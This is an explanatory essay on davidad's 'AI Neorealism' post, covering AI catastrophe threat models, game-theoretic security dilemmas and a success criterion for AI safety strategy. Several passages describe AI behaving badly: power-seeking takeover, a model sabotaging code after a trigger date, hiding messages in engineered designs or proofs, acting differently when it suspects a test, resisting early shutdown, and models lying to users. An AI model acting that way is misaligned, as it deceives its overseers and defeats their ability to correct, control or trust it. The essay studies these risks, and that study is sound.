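# davidad's "AI Neorealism": a threat model and success criterion for existential safety

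## The post and the five kinds of catastrophe it lists

*AI Neorealism* is a short post about which permanent disasters from advanced AI to plan against and what a good plan would look like. Its subtitle is "a threat model & success criterion for existential safety". The term "threat model" comes from computer security and means an account of what could go wrong. Existential safety means protection from a catastrophe from which Earth-originating life could never recover, such as extinction or a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow.

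David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, published the post on 15 December 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site where much thinking about AI safety first appears, and on the Alignment Forum, its sister site for research. GreaterWrong (2022), an alternative front end to LessWrong, lists it as a three-minute read with 67 points and one comment, a joke about the wording.

At the time, davidad was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and worked half-time at Protocol Labs, where davidad had co-invented the Filecoin data-storage protocols. According to davidad's CV, the fellowship began with metaethics, in the hope of aligning AIs with moral truth "in case that exists", then turned to the safety engineering that became the Open Agency Architecture and, later, the British government's Safeguarded AI programme. The post reads like a product of the second phase, since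 davidad doubts in it that aligning an AI with human values is on the critical path.

The post consists of a list of dangers, an assumption, a question and a criterion. The assumption is that when several solutions fit equally well, training yields the most dangerous one. The question is which strategy for building an AI would help "ethically end the acute risk period" without adding catastrophic risks worse than the status quo. davidad does not define the acute risk period, but it is the time during which someone's AI could cause an existential catastrophe and no lasting defence exists. The criterion is roughly that a plan should leave enough of the people who control AI better off by their own standards.

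### The title

davidad does not explain the title either. In the study of international relations, neorealism is the theory that Kenneth Waltz set out in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz wanted to know why states with very different governments behave so much alike, and found the answer in their situation: no authority stands above them. A state under attack has no police to call, so each must look after its own security, and what it can do depends mostly on how power is spread among the others. Scholars of this school call a world with one great power unipolar and a world with several multipolar. Writers on AI safety have taken the words over. In a multipolar scenario several AI systems, or their owners, hold comparable power; in a unipolar one a single system or owner dominates.

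Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that without a sovereign over them, even states content with the status quo may fail to reach goals they know they share. One reason is the security dilemma, which John Herz had named in 1950. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but that navy could also raid any coast and cut off any colony, whatever Britain intended. In an essay on arms control, Jervis added that only a world government could remove the possibility of war.

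The link between this theory and the post is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The fifth catastrophe on davidad's list is named "security dilemma". The criterion takes AI decision-makers' actual preferences as given, and davidad objects that strategies that fail it would need "unrealistic governance victories". But davidad also applies the word "neorealist" to the assumption about training. A theory of states has no bearing on that assumption, and "realist" there seems to mean little more than hard-headed. Davidad probably intended both senses.

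### Five kinds of catastrophe

The list starts with misuse. A person or group uses AI to destroy the world, or to take it over for good and lock in their own values. davidad names four sorts of system that could serve:

- an oracle, which only answers questions, as a large language model (LLM) can;
- an LLM that plays the part of an obedient agent and acts on the world through software interfaces;
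- an obedient agent that has learned by trial, error and reward, which is to say by reinforcement learning (RL);
- several systems interacting.

Much of this list involves "intent-aligned" AI, meaning AI that does what its operator wants. If the operator wants a plague, intent alignment contributes to the danger. The oracle need not take any action itself, because a human can act on its answers.

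In the power-seeking catastrophe, an AI destroys or seizes the world on its own account, using what davidad calls "advanced instruments of force projection". An LLM might do this by playing the part of a misaligned agent. An RL agent might do it through specification gaming, where it optimises the objective its designers wrote down so hard that the results are no longer what they meant. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded when its camera sees no dirt can cover the camera. In goal misgeneralisation, the written objective may be fine, but the agent has learned some other goal that earned the same reward during training. davidad describes such an agent as a "surprise mesa-optimiser", a learned system that unexpectedly runs its own search for ways to reach a goal. davidad thinks this is most likely in model-free RL, where the agent learns which actions earn reward without modelling its surroundings,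 but does not rule it out for any iterative algorithm rich enough for something like evolution to happen inside it. Finally, several AIs might coordinate through arrangements that exclude humans.

In the economic squeeze, AI acquires nearly all the means of production without weapons, through a long run of trades that are each innocent. Suppose human owners trade away 3 per cent of their remaining share of the world's capital every year, always for something they want more. After a century they hold less than 5 per cent of the world's capital. davidad expects this catastrophe to involve many interacting systems, but thinks that a single RL agent, or a tree of agents under one root, could also cause it, "especially" if its designers had succeeded in training it never to use force against people. If so, a partial remedy for power-seeking may only lead the AI to seek power through trade instead.

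In superpersuasion, an AI produces stimuli that reliably make people adopt its goals, whatever those goals are. An LLM might learn to do this just by extrapolating from persuasive human writing. An RL agent that learns from human approval might learn it because persuasion is a good way to win approval. davidad also mentions the mesa-optimiser again, mixtures of these, and many AIs that together shape a new human culture around an alien ideology. Superpersuasion disables the usual safeguard against the other dangers, which is a human who looks at what the AI is doing and objects.

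The last kind of catastrophe is the security dilemma. If AI-driven technology favours attack over defence, and partial success at alignment leaves AIs unable to make believable promises to one another, the best strategy for AI-enabled militaries may involve pre-emptive strikes, and the retaliation may escalate to existential catastrophe.

davidad calls all five plausible and ranks none of them. They overlap, because they answer different questions. Misuse is a matter of who wants the outcome; power-seeking, squeeze and persuasion differ in the means, which are force, trade and speech. In the security dilemma nobody need want the outcome at all. It is also the only one that davidad describes as "almost surely" multipolar. A single system is enough for misuse, for power-seeking and for superpersuasion, and might be enough for the squeeze. So a reader who takes the title to mean that the post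 concerns only rivalry between AI powers will misread most of the list. Nor does a large number of systems make a world multipolar: a tree of agents may have thousands of members and one owner.

### The security dilemma, worked through

In an example with made-up values, two powers have AI-run militaries. Each values peace at 60, striking first at 50, and being struck first at 10. If a power believes its rival will strike with probability *r*, the expected value of waiting is 60(1 − *r*) + 10*r*, or 60 − 50*r*. Striking is worth 50, so it is the better choice once *r* exceeds 0.2.

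Both powers would rather have peace than a successful first strike, and still a suspicion of one in five is enough to set them off. Each knows this about the other, which is itself a ground for suspicion. Better defences help: if the victim of a first strike keeps 40 instead of 10, the threshold rises to 0.5. (The 50 flatters the attacker a little, since two powers that strike at the same moment should both do worse. Put that outcome at 30 and the threshold moves from a fifth to a third.)

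A game like this, in which neither side wants to strike unless the other will, is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's hunters, who catch the stag if they all keep their posts and lose it if one runs off after a rabbit. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), thought that communication would easily settle such games, and found it farfetched that two states could fail at it. Thomas Schelling had suggested that a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" might push rational enemies into attacking; Robert Powell, whom Fearon cites, argued that no such dynamic exists between rational adversaries. Fearon may be too quick to rely on communication, because a state that plans to strike also gains if its rival believes it will wait, and so will announce that it is waiting, just as an honest state would. But his objection does apply to davidad's version, since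 the players in a stag hunt need only reassurance, not a binding promise.

Binding promises become necessary when a first strike is better than peace. If the value of striking first rises to 70 and a double strike is still worth 30, striking is the better choice whatever the rival does (70 against 60, or 30 against 10). Both sides therefore strike and get 30 each, when peace would have given them 60 each. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers without a sheriff. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers a quiet life to a gunfight. Repeated dealings do not solve the problem, because a gunslinger who wrongly trusts the other even once is killed.

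Fearon also gives the exact condition under which no peaceful division holds. Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 1. A wins a war with probability *p*f if it attacks first and *p*s if B does, and war costs the two sides *c*A and *c*B. A will keep a peace that gives it the share *x* only if *x* is at least *p*f − *c*A, and B will keep it only if *x* is at most *p*s + *c*B. No share satisfies both if *p*f − *p*s is greater than *c*A + *c*B. For example, if the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2 and each side's cost is 0.2, A needs at least 0.7 but B will accept A having at most 0.4. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 with the same costs, any share for A from 0.4 to 0.6 keeps the peace.

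The term "offence-dominant" in davidad's premise therefore needs care. The problem arises when the attacker has better odds. If new weapons instead make both total victory and total defeat more likely, war becomes a worse gamble for states that care most about survival, and Fearon concludes that peace may become easier. Fearon also doubts that first-strike advantages have ever ruled out peace by themselves. Even in July 1914, leaders did not think an attack was inevitable whatever the diplomats achieved. More plausibly, such advantages narrow the room for agreement and make other causes of war worse. The idea of a balance between offence and defence is itself disputed. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* describes the theory as still hotly contested after decades of scholarship, and *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* treats the idea that such a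 balance exists as the first misconception to correct.

A declining power can choose war even without a first-strike advantage, because it cannot trust what its rival will demand later. Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism underlies these preventive wars and pre-emptive attacks. Suppose a power has a 60 per cent chance of winning today against a rival that will be unbeatable next year, and values each year at nine-tenths of the year before. If holding the whole stake for the first year is worth 1, holding it for ever is worth 10. Peace gives the power at most 1 this year and nothing afterwards. War gives it 6 on average, less the cost of fighting, so it will fight unless the war costs more than 5, half the total value of the stake.

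AI fits this pattern well. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* estimates a more than 50% chance that a country which alone develops superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, after which nobody could hold it to its earlier treaties. Fearon thinks preventive motives have been the more common ones in history. davidad's argument would be almost as strong if it relied on shifts of power instead of the premise about offence.

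### Can a correctable AI make a promise?

The other premise is that AIs may be unable to commit themselves, "e.g. due to corrigibility". A corrigible AI lets its operators correct it, retrain it or shut it down. Safety researchers usually want this property, so it is an odd cause of catastrophe. davidad doesn't explain the reasoning, but presumably one AI can't rely on another's promise not to strike if the other's operators can change it later. Even if it could inspect the other AI and confirm that the promise was sincere, the operators could still retrain that AI afterward.

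Statesmen have the same difficulty. Jervis observed that, however attached they are to the status quo, they "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same ...". Operators can change a corrigible AI, so it may in effect have a new successor every day. On this view, corrigibility leaves operators with a commitment problem they already had. AIs with fixed purposes might have offered a way out of it.

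That escape may work in fewer cases than it seems to. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* accepts that credible commitment and the disclosure of private information can prevent some conflicts between AIs. But it adds that adopting the technologies that make cooperation possible may be risky early in a contest between several AIs, and that credible commitment and disclosure face basic computational hurdles. Conflicts that come from miscoordination, or from AIs that prefer conflict, need other remedies.

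The operators might be able to supply the promise instead, since states do bind themselves to some extent through treaties, inspections and the consequences of being caught. *Law-Following AI 3* gives a reason to expect less of this in future. AIs that follow their operators' intent by default have an incentive to break the law, which makes it harder for two leading nations to trust a deal not to race and to split the gains. Human soldiers may refuse an illegal order or leak it, and an army of obedient machines would lack that check. Inspection is also limited, because satellites can find a data centre but cannot show which algorithms run inside. davidad later worked in this area, and the CV lists a 2025 paper with Petrie, Aarne and Ammann on hardware-enabled guarantees for AI compute.

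Correctability has a different role in work on war between AIs and humans, where it is something the two sides dispute. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, starts from Fearon's model, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of what the two sides are fighting over. If one side wins with probability *p*, their expected gains from war are *p*(1 − *d*) and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These add up to less than the whole, so some division must be better for both. They fight when they disagree about *p* or cannot trust each other to keep the bargain. An off-switch is one of the things they would bargain over, but an AI that accepts one becomes weaker and must expect worse terms in the next round. Designers who build in correctability from the start avoid this dispute, but they risk the conflict davidad describes, in which correctability stops AIs from reaching a settlement with each other.

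How far correctability prevents commitment depends on what the operators may change and what the AI has promised. An off-switch doesn't undermine a promise not to attack, since an AI that is off attacks nobody. It does undermine a promise to retaliate or to defend an ally, and deterrence rests on such promises. Retraining threatens both kinds of promise. One proposal in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* is an AI that refuses to help its own country disempower others. The refusal would make the country's assurances believable only if the country could not train it away. Such an AI could still accept shutdown at any time, and even retraining, provided that any change to this refusal required the rival's consent. davidad's premise is therefore strong for an AI that one side may rewrite at will, but much weaker for an AI with this one restriction on retraining. The rival would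 still need some way to check that the AI in the data centre is the one with the restriction.

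## The assumption that training yields the most dangerous function that fits

davidad does not try to block the five kinds of catastrophe one at a time, since any list may miss something. The post relies on an assumption about training instead. When several functions do equally well on the training objective, "ties are broken in favour of functions with the worst existential-risk implications" for the class of worlds in which they may run. A function here is a rule that gives an output for every input, and every trained neural network computes one. Ties arise because training scores a network only on the inputs it meets there, and two networks can agree on all of those and disagree about the next one. davidad calls this a quasi-worst-case assumption. It needs no hostile force in the training process, because bad luck with the random numbers that training starts from would be enough.

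The post has no formula, but one way to write the assumption is to let *T* be the set of functions that get the best score on the training objective, *W* the class of worlds where the AI may run, and *R*(*f*, *W*) the existential risk of running the function *f* in that class. The assumption is then that training yields the member of *T* with the largest *R*(*f*, *W*). Real training stops short of the best score, so *T* should also include functions that come close to it.

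A function may be deadly in one world and harmless in another, and the post does not say how to combine the two into a single *R*. Suppose three functions fit the training equally well, and consider their chances of causing a catastrophe in the real world and in a decoy world:

| Function | Real world | Decoy world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

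B might produce an attack on a control system that real power grids use but the decoy's grids do not. C might produce a cruder attack that works half the time in either world. If *W* holds only the real world, the assumption implies that training yields B, and the real risk is 0.9. If the AI can't distinguish the two worlds from its inputs, and *R* is the average risk across them, training yields C, and the real risk falls to 0.5. But if "worst" means the highest risk in any single world, training yields B again, and the decoy does not reduce the real risk.

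Averaging fits better with davidad's next point, that the clause about a class of worlds makes it possible to hide facts about our world from an arbitrarily powerful model. A full worst-case assumption would rule this out. Even on the averaged reading, hiding facts helps only against attacks that depend on them. With nine decoys instead of one, B's average falls to 0.09, while C's stays at 0.5 if its attack works everywhere. It is also hard to hide much from a language model trained on a large part of what people have written.

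### Why not trust what networks usually learn?

"Prosaic" alignment, the attempt to align AI built by roughly today's methods, is a less pessimistic approach. It relies on inductive bias, a learning method's tendency to arrive at some solutions rather than others that fit the data equally well. For example, most people shown 2, 4, 6 continue with 8, although a rule that continues with 1,000 fits just as well. Neural networks also have inductive biases, which researchers can study.

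davidad declines to rely on those leanings because they may change. As networks grow, there may be a phase transition, a sudden shift like water freezing, that alters both what they can do and which solutions they favour. The post compares this, "vaguely", to the point in evolution when animals began to pass on knowledge through culture. Someone who had studied only the animals before that point would have been badly placed to predict what came after it.

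This is a reason for caution, but it does not show that training is likely to yield the worst function. The assumption works like an engineer's rule that a bridge must hold with every lane full of lorries. If training large networks tends to yield benign functions, a developer who follows davidad puts work into protection that wasn't needed, and may fall behind a developer who doesn't.

### Bad outputs instead of hidden optimisers

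davidad counts two networks as the same function if they give the same output for every possible input, whatever goes on inside them. Much writing on AI risk describes a deceptive optimiser inside a trained network, which behaves well until it has a chance to act on its own goal. davidad replaces this optimiser with a function that gives capable but harmful outputs on inputs unlike those in training.

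A model might write sound code in every test but sabotage code when the date in its prompt is later than 2030. One could describe it as biding its time, or only as producing bad outputs for certain inputs. The second description is enough for trying to prove that no such inputs exist. Later that month davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, called inner misalignment, where a system has learned a goal other than the intended one, "a story" about why bad behaviour on new inputs might occur. The harm comes from the behaviour, and a proof that rules out the behaviour does so whatever might have caused it.

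Without such a proof, the story of a model that waits for its chance is useful. Nobody can test every input, and the story helps testers choose which ones to try, such as prompts which suggest that no human will check the work. Looking inside the network may also give evidence about untested inputs. And two networks that compute the same function today may compute different ones after the same further training, because training adjusts their weights, which may differ. The function view therefore suits a finished and fully checked system much better than one that its makers are still retraining.

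### A timer built into the reward

davidad proposes two ways to make progress under the assumption. One is to build a safety guarantee into the training objective, so that every function tied for the best score has the desired property. The other is to obtain guarantees about the particular function that training has produced.

In another post of December 2022, davidad gave an example of the first, a reward that makes an agent shut itself down by a deadline. The agent earns its normal reward until the deadline. After that it gets nothing if it has shut down, and a very large penalty if it hasn't. Suppose the task lasts 600 steps, each step earns between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 1,000 times the greatest possible total, or 600,000. A policy that fails to shut down with probability *q* then has an expected reward of at most 600 − 600,000*q*, which is negative if *q* exceeds one in a thousand.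 A policy that is certain to shut down gets at least 0, so the best policy must shut down with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. In general, if the penalty is *C* times the greatest possible gain, the probability is at least 1 − 1/*C*. The proof requires that some policy is certain to shut down.

A timer avoids a problem that earlier work on off-switches failed to solve. An agent whose goals depend on whether somebody presses a switch tends to have a reason to prevent or cause the press. A timer avoids this because nobody has to press it, but that also means nobody can use it to correct the agent. davidad accepted a reader's point that it hardly counts as corrigibility.

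The agent may still resist an early shutdown. A robot with ten minutes to fold laundry has no use for a plan to take over the world that needs a day. But it might be able to secure itself against interference in two minutes. That would take a fifth of its working time, which davidad thinks might be worthwhile if the robot saw more than a 20 per cent chance of being switched off early. The alignment researcher John Wentworth pointed out that trade is another risk, because somebody with long-term plans could help with the laundry in return for a favour whose effects outlast the robot.

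A worse problem is that the proof concerns policies that are optimal in every situation, but training scores a policy only in the situations that come up. A function that shuts down on time in every training episode but keeps running in some situation outside training gets the same score as one that always shuts down on time. Under the quasi-worst-case assumption, we should expect training to produce the one that keeps running. davidad's post lists this problem among its caveats. *Open Problems with Myopia* similarly distinguishes training that rewards only the short term from a system that thinks only about the short term, and warns that a time limit does not rule out deception.

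That is why davidad also wants guarantees about the individual function. Model-checking mathematically searches everything a system could do, within a formal model of its surroundings, for any violation of a stated requirement. A regret bound limits how far a policy can fall short of the best available one, and a policy certificate limits how badly a policy can do in an upcoming episode. Of these, model-checking bears most directly on catastrophe. A regret bound may allow one disaster among a million good decisions, unless the measure of regret gives that disaster enough weight.

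### Questions with only one right answer

By 2026 davidad had another way to deal with ties, by writing problems that have only one best answer. In a July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, he described a superintelligence in a sealed container that receives engineering problems in a formal language. It might have to design a protective mask with a given cost, weight and efficiency. Many designs would qualify, and a hostile AI could choose one that serves its own ends, for instance one with a hidden message engraved in it. If a mask has 200 places where a tiny ridge may point either way, the ridges can encode a message of 25 characters. The specification therefore adds a ranked list of perhaps 50 tie-breakers, such as the smoothest surface and the most even curvature, until only one design is best. The AI must also supply a proof that its answer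 is that design.

This removes much of the freedom that makes the assumption worrying. If every function must return the same answer or fail the check, it doesn't matter which of the tied functions training produced. The check also applies to each answer separately, so nobody needs to verify a vast network.

The AI still has some freedom. It can decline to answer, which davidad regards as harmless, but a pattern of refusals over a thousand questions could also carry a message. A theorem usually has many proofs, so the AI could also hide something in the proof that it cannot hide in the mask, unless only a simple checking program reads the proof. These leaks look manageable, but a mistake in the specification is more serious, because the single best answer to a badly written question may be dangerous and the proof will still certify it. The method also does nothing to prevent misuse, since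 a weapon can have a unique best design too.

It also covers only part of what people want from AI. davidad estimates that tasks people could specify this tightly produce 5 to 12 per cent of GDP. Advice, teaching and most management have no unique answers. For those tasks, a developer must still trust the function or limit what it can do.

### From the seventies to under five per cent

davidad has since become much more willing to trust it. In the Cognitive Revolution interview, davidad recalled a probability of doom "in the 70s" in 2022 and put it at less than 5 per cent now. Between the two came a written conversation in early 2026 with Vals, the pseudonym of a teacher of AI safety. There Vals and davidad, in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, discussed a risk of 5–8 per cent, which davidad still considered unacceptable. Transformer's *No,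 alignment isn’t solved* gives the estimate before that as 40–50 per cent, for human extinction. The figures are compatible if davidad's estimate had already fallen between 2022 and 2026, or if "doom" covers more than extinction.

The definition of doom may also have changed. The 2022 list of catastrophes includes the economic squeeze, in which humans lose most of their influence without any violence. In the interview, davidad called the gradual disempowerment of biological humans "100% inevitable" and not necessarily bad, and told Vals that keeping the distant future under recognisably human control was an "anti-goal". Part of the fall from the seventies may therefore come from no longer counting such a loss of influence as doom. The new figure also excludes a 20 or 30 per cent chance that power ends up concentrated in a way that is dystopian but not catastrophic.

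davidad assigns about one of the 5 percentage points to being wrong in thinking that AI tends towards wisdom. The other points go to a biological attack, a military first strike, a war between two strong but violent coalitions, and competition for land in which solar farms displace the farms that feed people. So the danger that the quasi-worst-case assumption was designed for now accounts for about a fifth of a much smaller total.

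The reasons start with AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go only by playing against itself and beat an earlier program that had learned from human games. To davidad, this showed that an AI could gain dangerous strategic skill without absorbing any human values. Developers of large language models, by contrast, first train them on an enormous amount of human writing and only then train them to pursue goals. davidad told Vals that this order matters a great deal, because specifying good values from scratch through rewards alone would be almost impossibly hard, while human writing already contains enough information about them, along with a lot of rubbish.

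According to davidad, models have written and selected training data for their successors since 2024, and those successors in turn produce better data. davidad thinks current models have started in the right "basin", a set of starting points from which repeated self-improvement leads towards good values.

The argument also draws on experiments in which a model fine-tuned on insecure code began to praise Hitler. davidad infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training a model to be good in one area should also make it better in others. Rewarding a model just for passing tests would have the opposite effect, because some ways to pass a test are dishonest. davidad blames such training for the habitual lying of OpenAI's o3, and expects the market to correct it because misaligned products don't sell. That last step is weak, since buyers can avoid only the dishonesty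 that somebody has noticed.

Many functions fit the human writing and the later rewards equally well, and davidad now trusts the inductive bias of training to find a benign one. The old reason for doubt still applies. In *Dialogue*, a debate with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects aimed at slowing AI development, davidad claimed that models went through a "phase transition" somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, after which they had grasped what it means to be good. If one sudden change has altered what networks learn, another may too, and it could be for the worse.

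Much of davidad's confidence comes from long conversations with models, and davidad acknowledges that people who haven't had that experience should not adopt the conclusion just because davidad is convinced. Alfour argued that such conversations are poor evidence even for the person who has them, because people who spend a thousand hours with anything come to share its associations and tastes, and a model also adapts to the person it is talking to. davidad agreed that staying away from language models would have been better for "my own epistemic integrity", but thought somebody had to find out what was going on inside them.

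Alfour's other objection was that the models lie, in conversation and when writing code. davidad conceded that they often try to deceive their users, and attributed this to test-driven training and hostile instructions from developers. On this view, a model may understand goodness without reliably acting on it, as a student who understands calculus may still make mistakes in an exam. The comparison is fair to the theory, but it makes the theory hard to test, because it counts good behaviour as support and dismisses any bad behaviour as a mistake.

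Researchers who work directly on the problem were more guarded. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, told Transformer early in 2026 that the field was still working "on easy mode" because models weren't yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expected many methods to break down once models were far beyond human ability. Both were worried about generalizing from the systems people have observed to much stronger ones, which davidad refused to do in his 2022 post.

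Claude also complicates the claim that good behaviour spreads. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed davidad for The Cognitive Revolution, pointed out that many users consider Claude the best-aligned model, yet it plays ruthlessly in business simulations run by the company Andon Labs. davidad guesses that Anthropic causes this by telling Claude, during reinforcement learning, that it is in an evaluation and that trying to break things there is good. Claude would then learn that evaluations are games in which the usual rules don't count. If so, its good conduct depends on what situation it thinks it is in. We would expect this if many functions fit the training and differ elsewhere, but it does not show that training picks the worst of them.

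Tests may not reveal which function training has picked. A model that can recognise a test can behave well there and differently in real use, and davidad accepts that more capable models are more aware that they may be in a test. This suspicion doesn't prove that a model behaves differently in real use, but it makes a good test result weaker evidence. It also weakens the evidence from davidad's conversations with models, since davidad says that models are guarded with strangers because they suspect an evaluation.

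davidad's answer to the remaining unreliability is to use many AIs together. If each of 20 has a one-in-a-thousand chance of turning on its users on a given day, a majority will almost never do so at once. For independent failures the chance is about 2 in 10²⁸. But 20 copies of one network compute one function, and an input that sets off one copy may set off the rest. If just one failure in a hundred has a cause that all 20 share, the daily chance rises to one in 100,000, which comes to about 3.6 per cent over ten years. davidad thinks that giving the copies different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, is probably enough diversity, and that different weights would be better still. Under the 2022 assumption only the different weights would offer much comfort, and even those might share a fault if their makers had trained them on the same data.

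## What counts as success: a plan that enough decision-makers would prefer

Even with guarantees about a trained system, people have to decide what to do with it. davidad's core question in *AI Neorealism* is which strategy would best help to "ethically end the acute risk period" without adding risks worse than the status quo.

A strategy includes who builds the AI, when, and with whose agreement, as well as how it is designed. The AI only has to help, so treaties and human-run defences may also contribute. Some writers define the acute risk period more broadly. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* includes any time when people can destroy civilisation, for example by nuclear war, and places the end of the period at the point when civilisation has spread so far across the stars that no single act could destroy it. An AI that only protected the world from other AIs would end the period under davidad's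 definition but not under this broader one.

The clause about the status quo sets a relative standard. If the present course carries a 30 per cent chance of catastrophe, an AI that removes this danger but has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe itself would pass, although that risk would be unacceptable in an airliner. An AI with a 25 per cent chance of causing one would also pass, which is presumably why davidad asks for the best strategy and not just an acceptable one.

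davidad doesn't explain "ethically", the vaguest word in the question, but it probably rules out a developer ending the danger by seizing every data centre on Earth. The phrase about the acute risk period is older than the post, and those who used it earlier said less about consent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. Humanity would first need to end the acute risk period, probably with some technology that an AI built for a few engineering tasks could develop, and would then need a stable period to work out what it wants. MIRI thought the acute risk period would most likely be ended by a project with strong security, closed research, trustworthy command and enough of a lead to spend time on safety. The project might be a multinational collaboration, but its success depends on its lead rather than its rivals' agreement.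 A rival that sees the lead growing has a motive to strike before it falls further behind, as a declining power does.

### Safety before full alignment

davidad also separates the core question from two more familiar ones: how to align an AI with human values, "including all that is good and beautiful", and how to build one that does whatever its operators specify. davidad treats each as a useful subproblem at most. Obedience does nothing about misuse. As for human values, davidad wrote under the Open Agency Architecture post that he would prefer AIs people could trust as virtuous moral agents, but feared that somebody would build dangerous AI before such work succeeded. A defensive AI that needs less insight into morality could buy time. It would be a stop-gap, and humanity would still need the more ambitious kind of alignment in the long run, "on pain of astronomical waste".

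In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (2023), which davidad proofread, Kolly and Segerie explain why the stop-gap should be easier using his analogy that you can protect your hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels, even if you understand nothing about music. They add that relying on such a partial solution for decades could be risky, since the AI would have great influence throughout.

The only commenter on *AI Neorealism* joked that davidad had missed an opportunity by not calling the idea "the safety-first approach", but did not discuss the criterion of success. *Safety First*, a January 2024 post that links to davidad's, used the slogan for the hypothesis that avoiding disaster and getting everything we want are separate goals.

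### The criterion, part by part

Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. davidad asks for a "strong" one, which most naturally means that every member of the stated group gains relative to the "default (or other) AI strategy profile". In game theory, a strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. The default might be a race in which every developer skimps on safety. The criterion therefore compares outcomes when everyone's strategy changes, rather than when one developer changes strategy and the rest carry on as before. The words "or other" mean that a plan should also beat competing plans.

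The plan must benefit an "implementation-adequate coalition" of the people whose decisions about AI matter. davidad describes this as roughly a weighted majority, but doesn't say what the weights measure. They could be computing power, money, control of chip factories or the legal power to shut down others' projects. A majority is only a rough guide. If developers with 60 per cent of the world's AI chips adopt a slow and safe plan, but somebody with 10 per cent can still build the dangerous system, the coalition isn't adequate.

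Each member judges the plan by "their actual preferences", so a plan fails if it works only once company heads stop wanting money or presidents stop wanting power. But these are the preferences they would have if they were well-informed, "to an extent that is feasible in reality", so a plan can rely on correcting leaders' mistakes about the facts.

Safety researchers more often ask whether a safe AI is competitive, meaning about as cheap and capable as an unsafe one. They reason that a developer who accepts a large "alignment tax", the added expense or lost capability that comes with making AI safe, will fall behind those who don't. davidad thinks decision-makers could still accept a plan that fails this test, because everyone who shares the burden would also avoid catastrophe.

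Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, works through a plan that fails it by a wide margin. For ten years everyone uses the most advanced AI only with quantitative safety guarantees, and earns about 17 per cent of what unrestricted AI would have brought in. At a discount rate of 5.33 per cent a year, those ten years hold about 40 per cent of the value of all future returns, so the plan costs roughly a third of the total. A company that did this alone would be earning a sixth of its rivals' returns. For all the parties together, a third is a good price if the alternative is an even chance of losing everything, as the example assumes. (davidad chose the even chance as the figure that expresses the least confidence, not as an estimate from evidence.)

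davidad's claim that strategies which fail the criterion would need unrealistic governance victories is close to true by definition. Governments do force companies to accept rules that they dislike, but a government that can do so is itself a decision-maker with a great deal of weight. The open question is what such people want, and what they would want if they knew more.

### A race between three developers

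Suppose three developers have 50, 30 and 20 per cent of the weight, and these are also their chances of winning a race to advanced AI. Each values winning at 100, a rival's win at 30 and catastrophe at 0. They can instead adopt a joint plan that is worth 60 to each if it avoids catastrophe. The plan has a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, so its expected value is 57. The race is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 30 = 65 to the leader if it carries no risk of catastrophe, and 65(1 − *q*) if the risk is *q*.

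| Developer | Race, no risk | Race, 2% risk | Race, 30% risk | Joint plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader (50%) | 65 | 63.7 | 45.5 | 57 |
| Second (30%) | 51 | 50.0 | 35.7 | 57 |
| Third (20%) | 44 | 43.1 | 30.8 | 57 |

The two smaller developers prefer the joint plan whatever the risk, but together they have only half the weight, which is not a majority. The leader prefers it only if *q* exceeds about 12 per cent. A leader who believes the risk is 2 per cent will refuse, but the same leader, with the same motives, will accept after learning that it is 30 per cent.

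Equal shares make agreement harder than it has to be. If the parties can divide the proceeds like money, the plan gives them 180 to share, which is worth 171 after allowing for the plan's own risk. The race is worth at most 160 to the three together. So even if the race's risk is only 2 per cent, they can all gain from the plan if the leader gets at least 67 or so. The leader could get as much as 82 before one of the others would do better by racing.

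This range can itself make agreement harder. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* describes how two parties may fail to settle on one of several deals, each of which is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other deal would help one party without hurting another. Greater intelligence does not necessarily solve this problem. Even a superintelligent Kennedy and a superintelligent Khrushchev might not have been sure of resolving the Cuban missile crisis. The commitment problem also recurs, because the leader gives up its lead now in return for a larger share later, when it may no longer be strong enough to insist on receiving it.

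### Why members might defect

A plan can make everyone better off and still collapse, because each member might do better still by cheating while the others comply. Dalrymple's 2024 document has a model of this, with two players who each choose between a safe design and mainstream AI. An accident is worth 0, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 1. The risk of an accident is 50 per cent with mainstream AI and 0.6 per cent with the safe design. A player who stays safe against a mainstream rival wins only 5 per cent of the time, and losing to mainstream AI that turns out well is worth 0.1. One player's expected values are then:

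| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| Choose safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Choose mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

This is a stag hunt, so two players who trust each other will both choose the safe design.

With an accident risk of 20 per cent, cheating on a safe rival is worth 0.79, compared with 0.66 for complying. Racing is now the better choice whatever the rival does, although a race between the two is worth only 0.44 to each, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. With the model's other settings unchanged, the game changes type when the accident risk is about 34 per cent.

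But the safe plan is a Pareto improvement over the race at any level of risk, because two racers can never expect more than 0.55 each. davidad's criterion is therefore too weak on its own. In this model, every plan that two players could sustain without enforcement meets it, but so do plans that both players would break.

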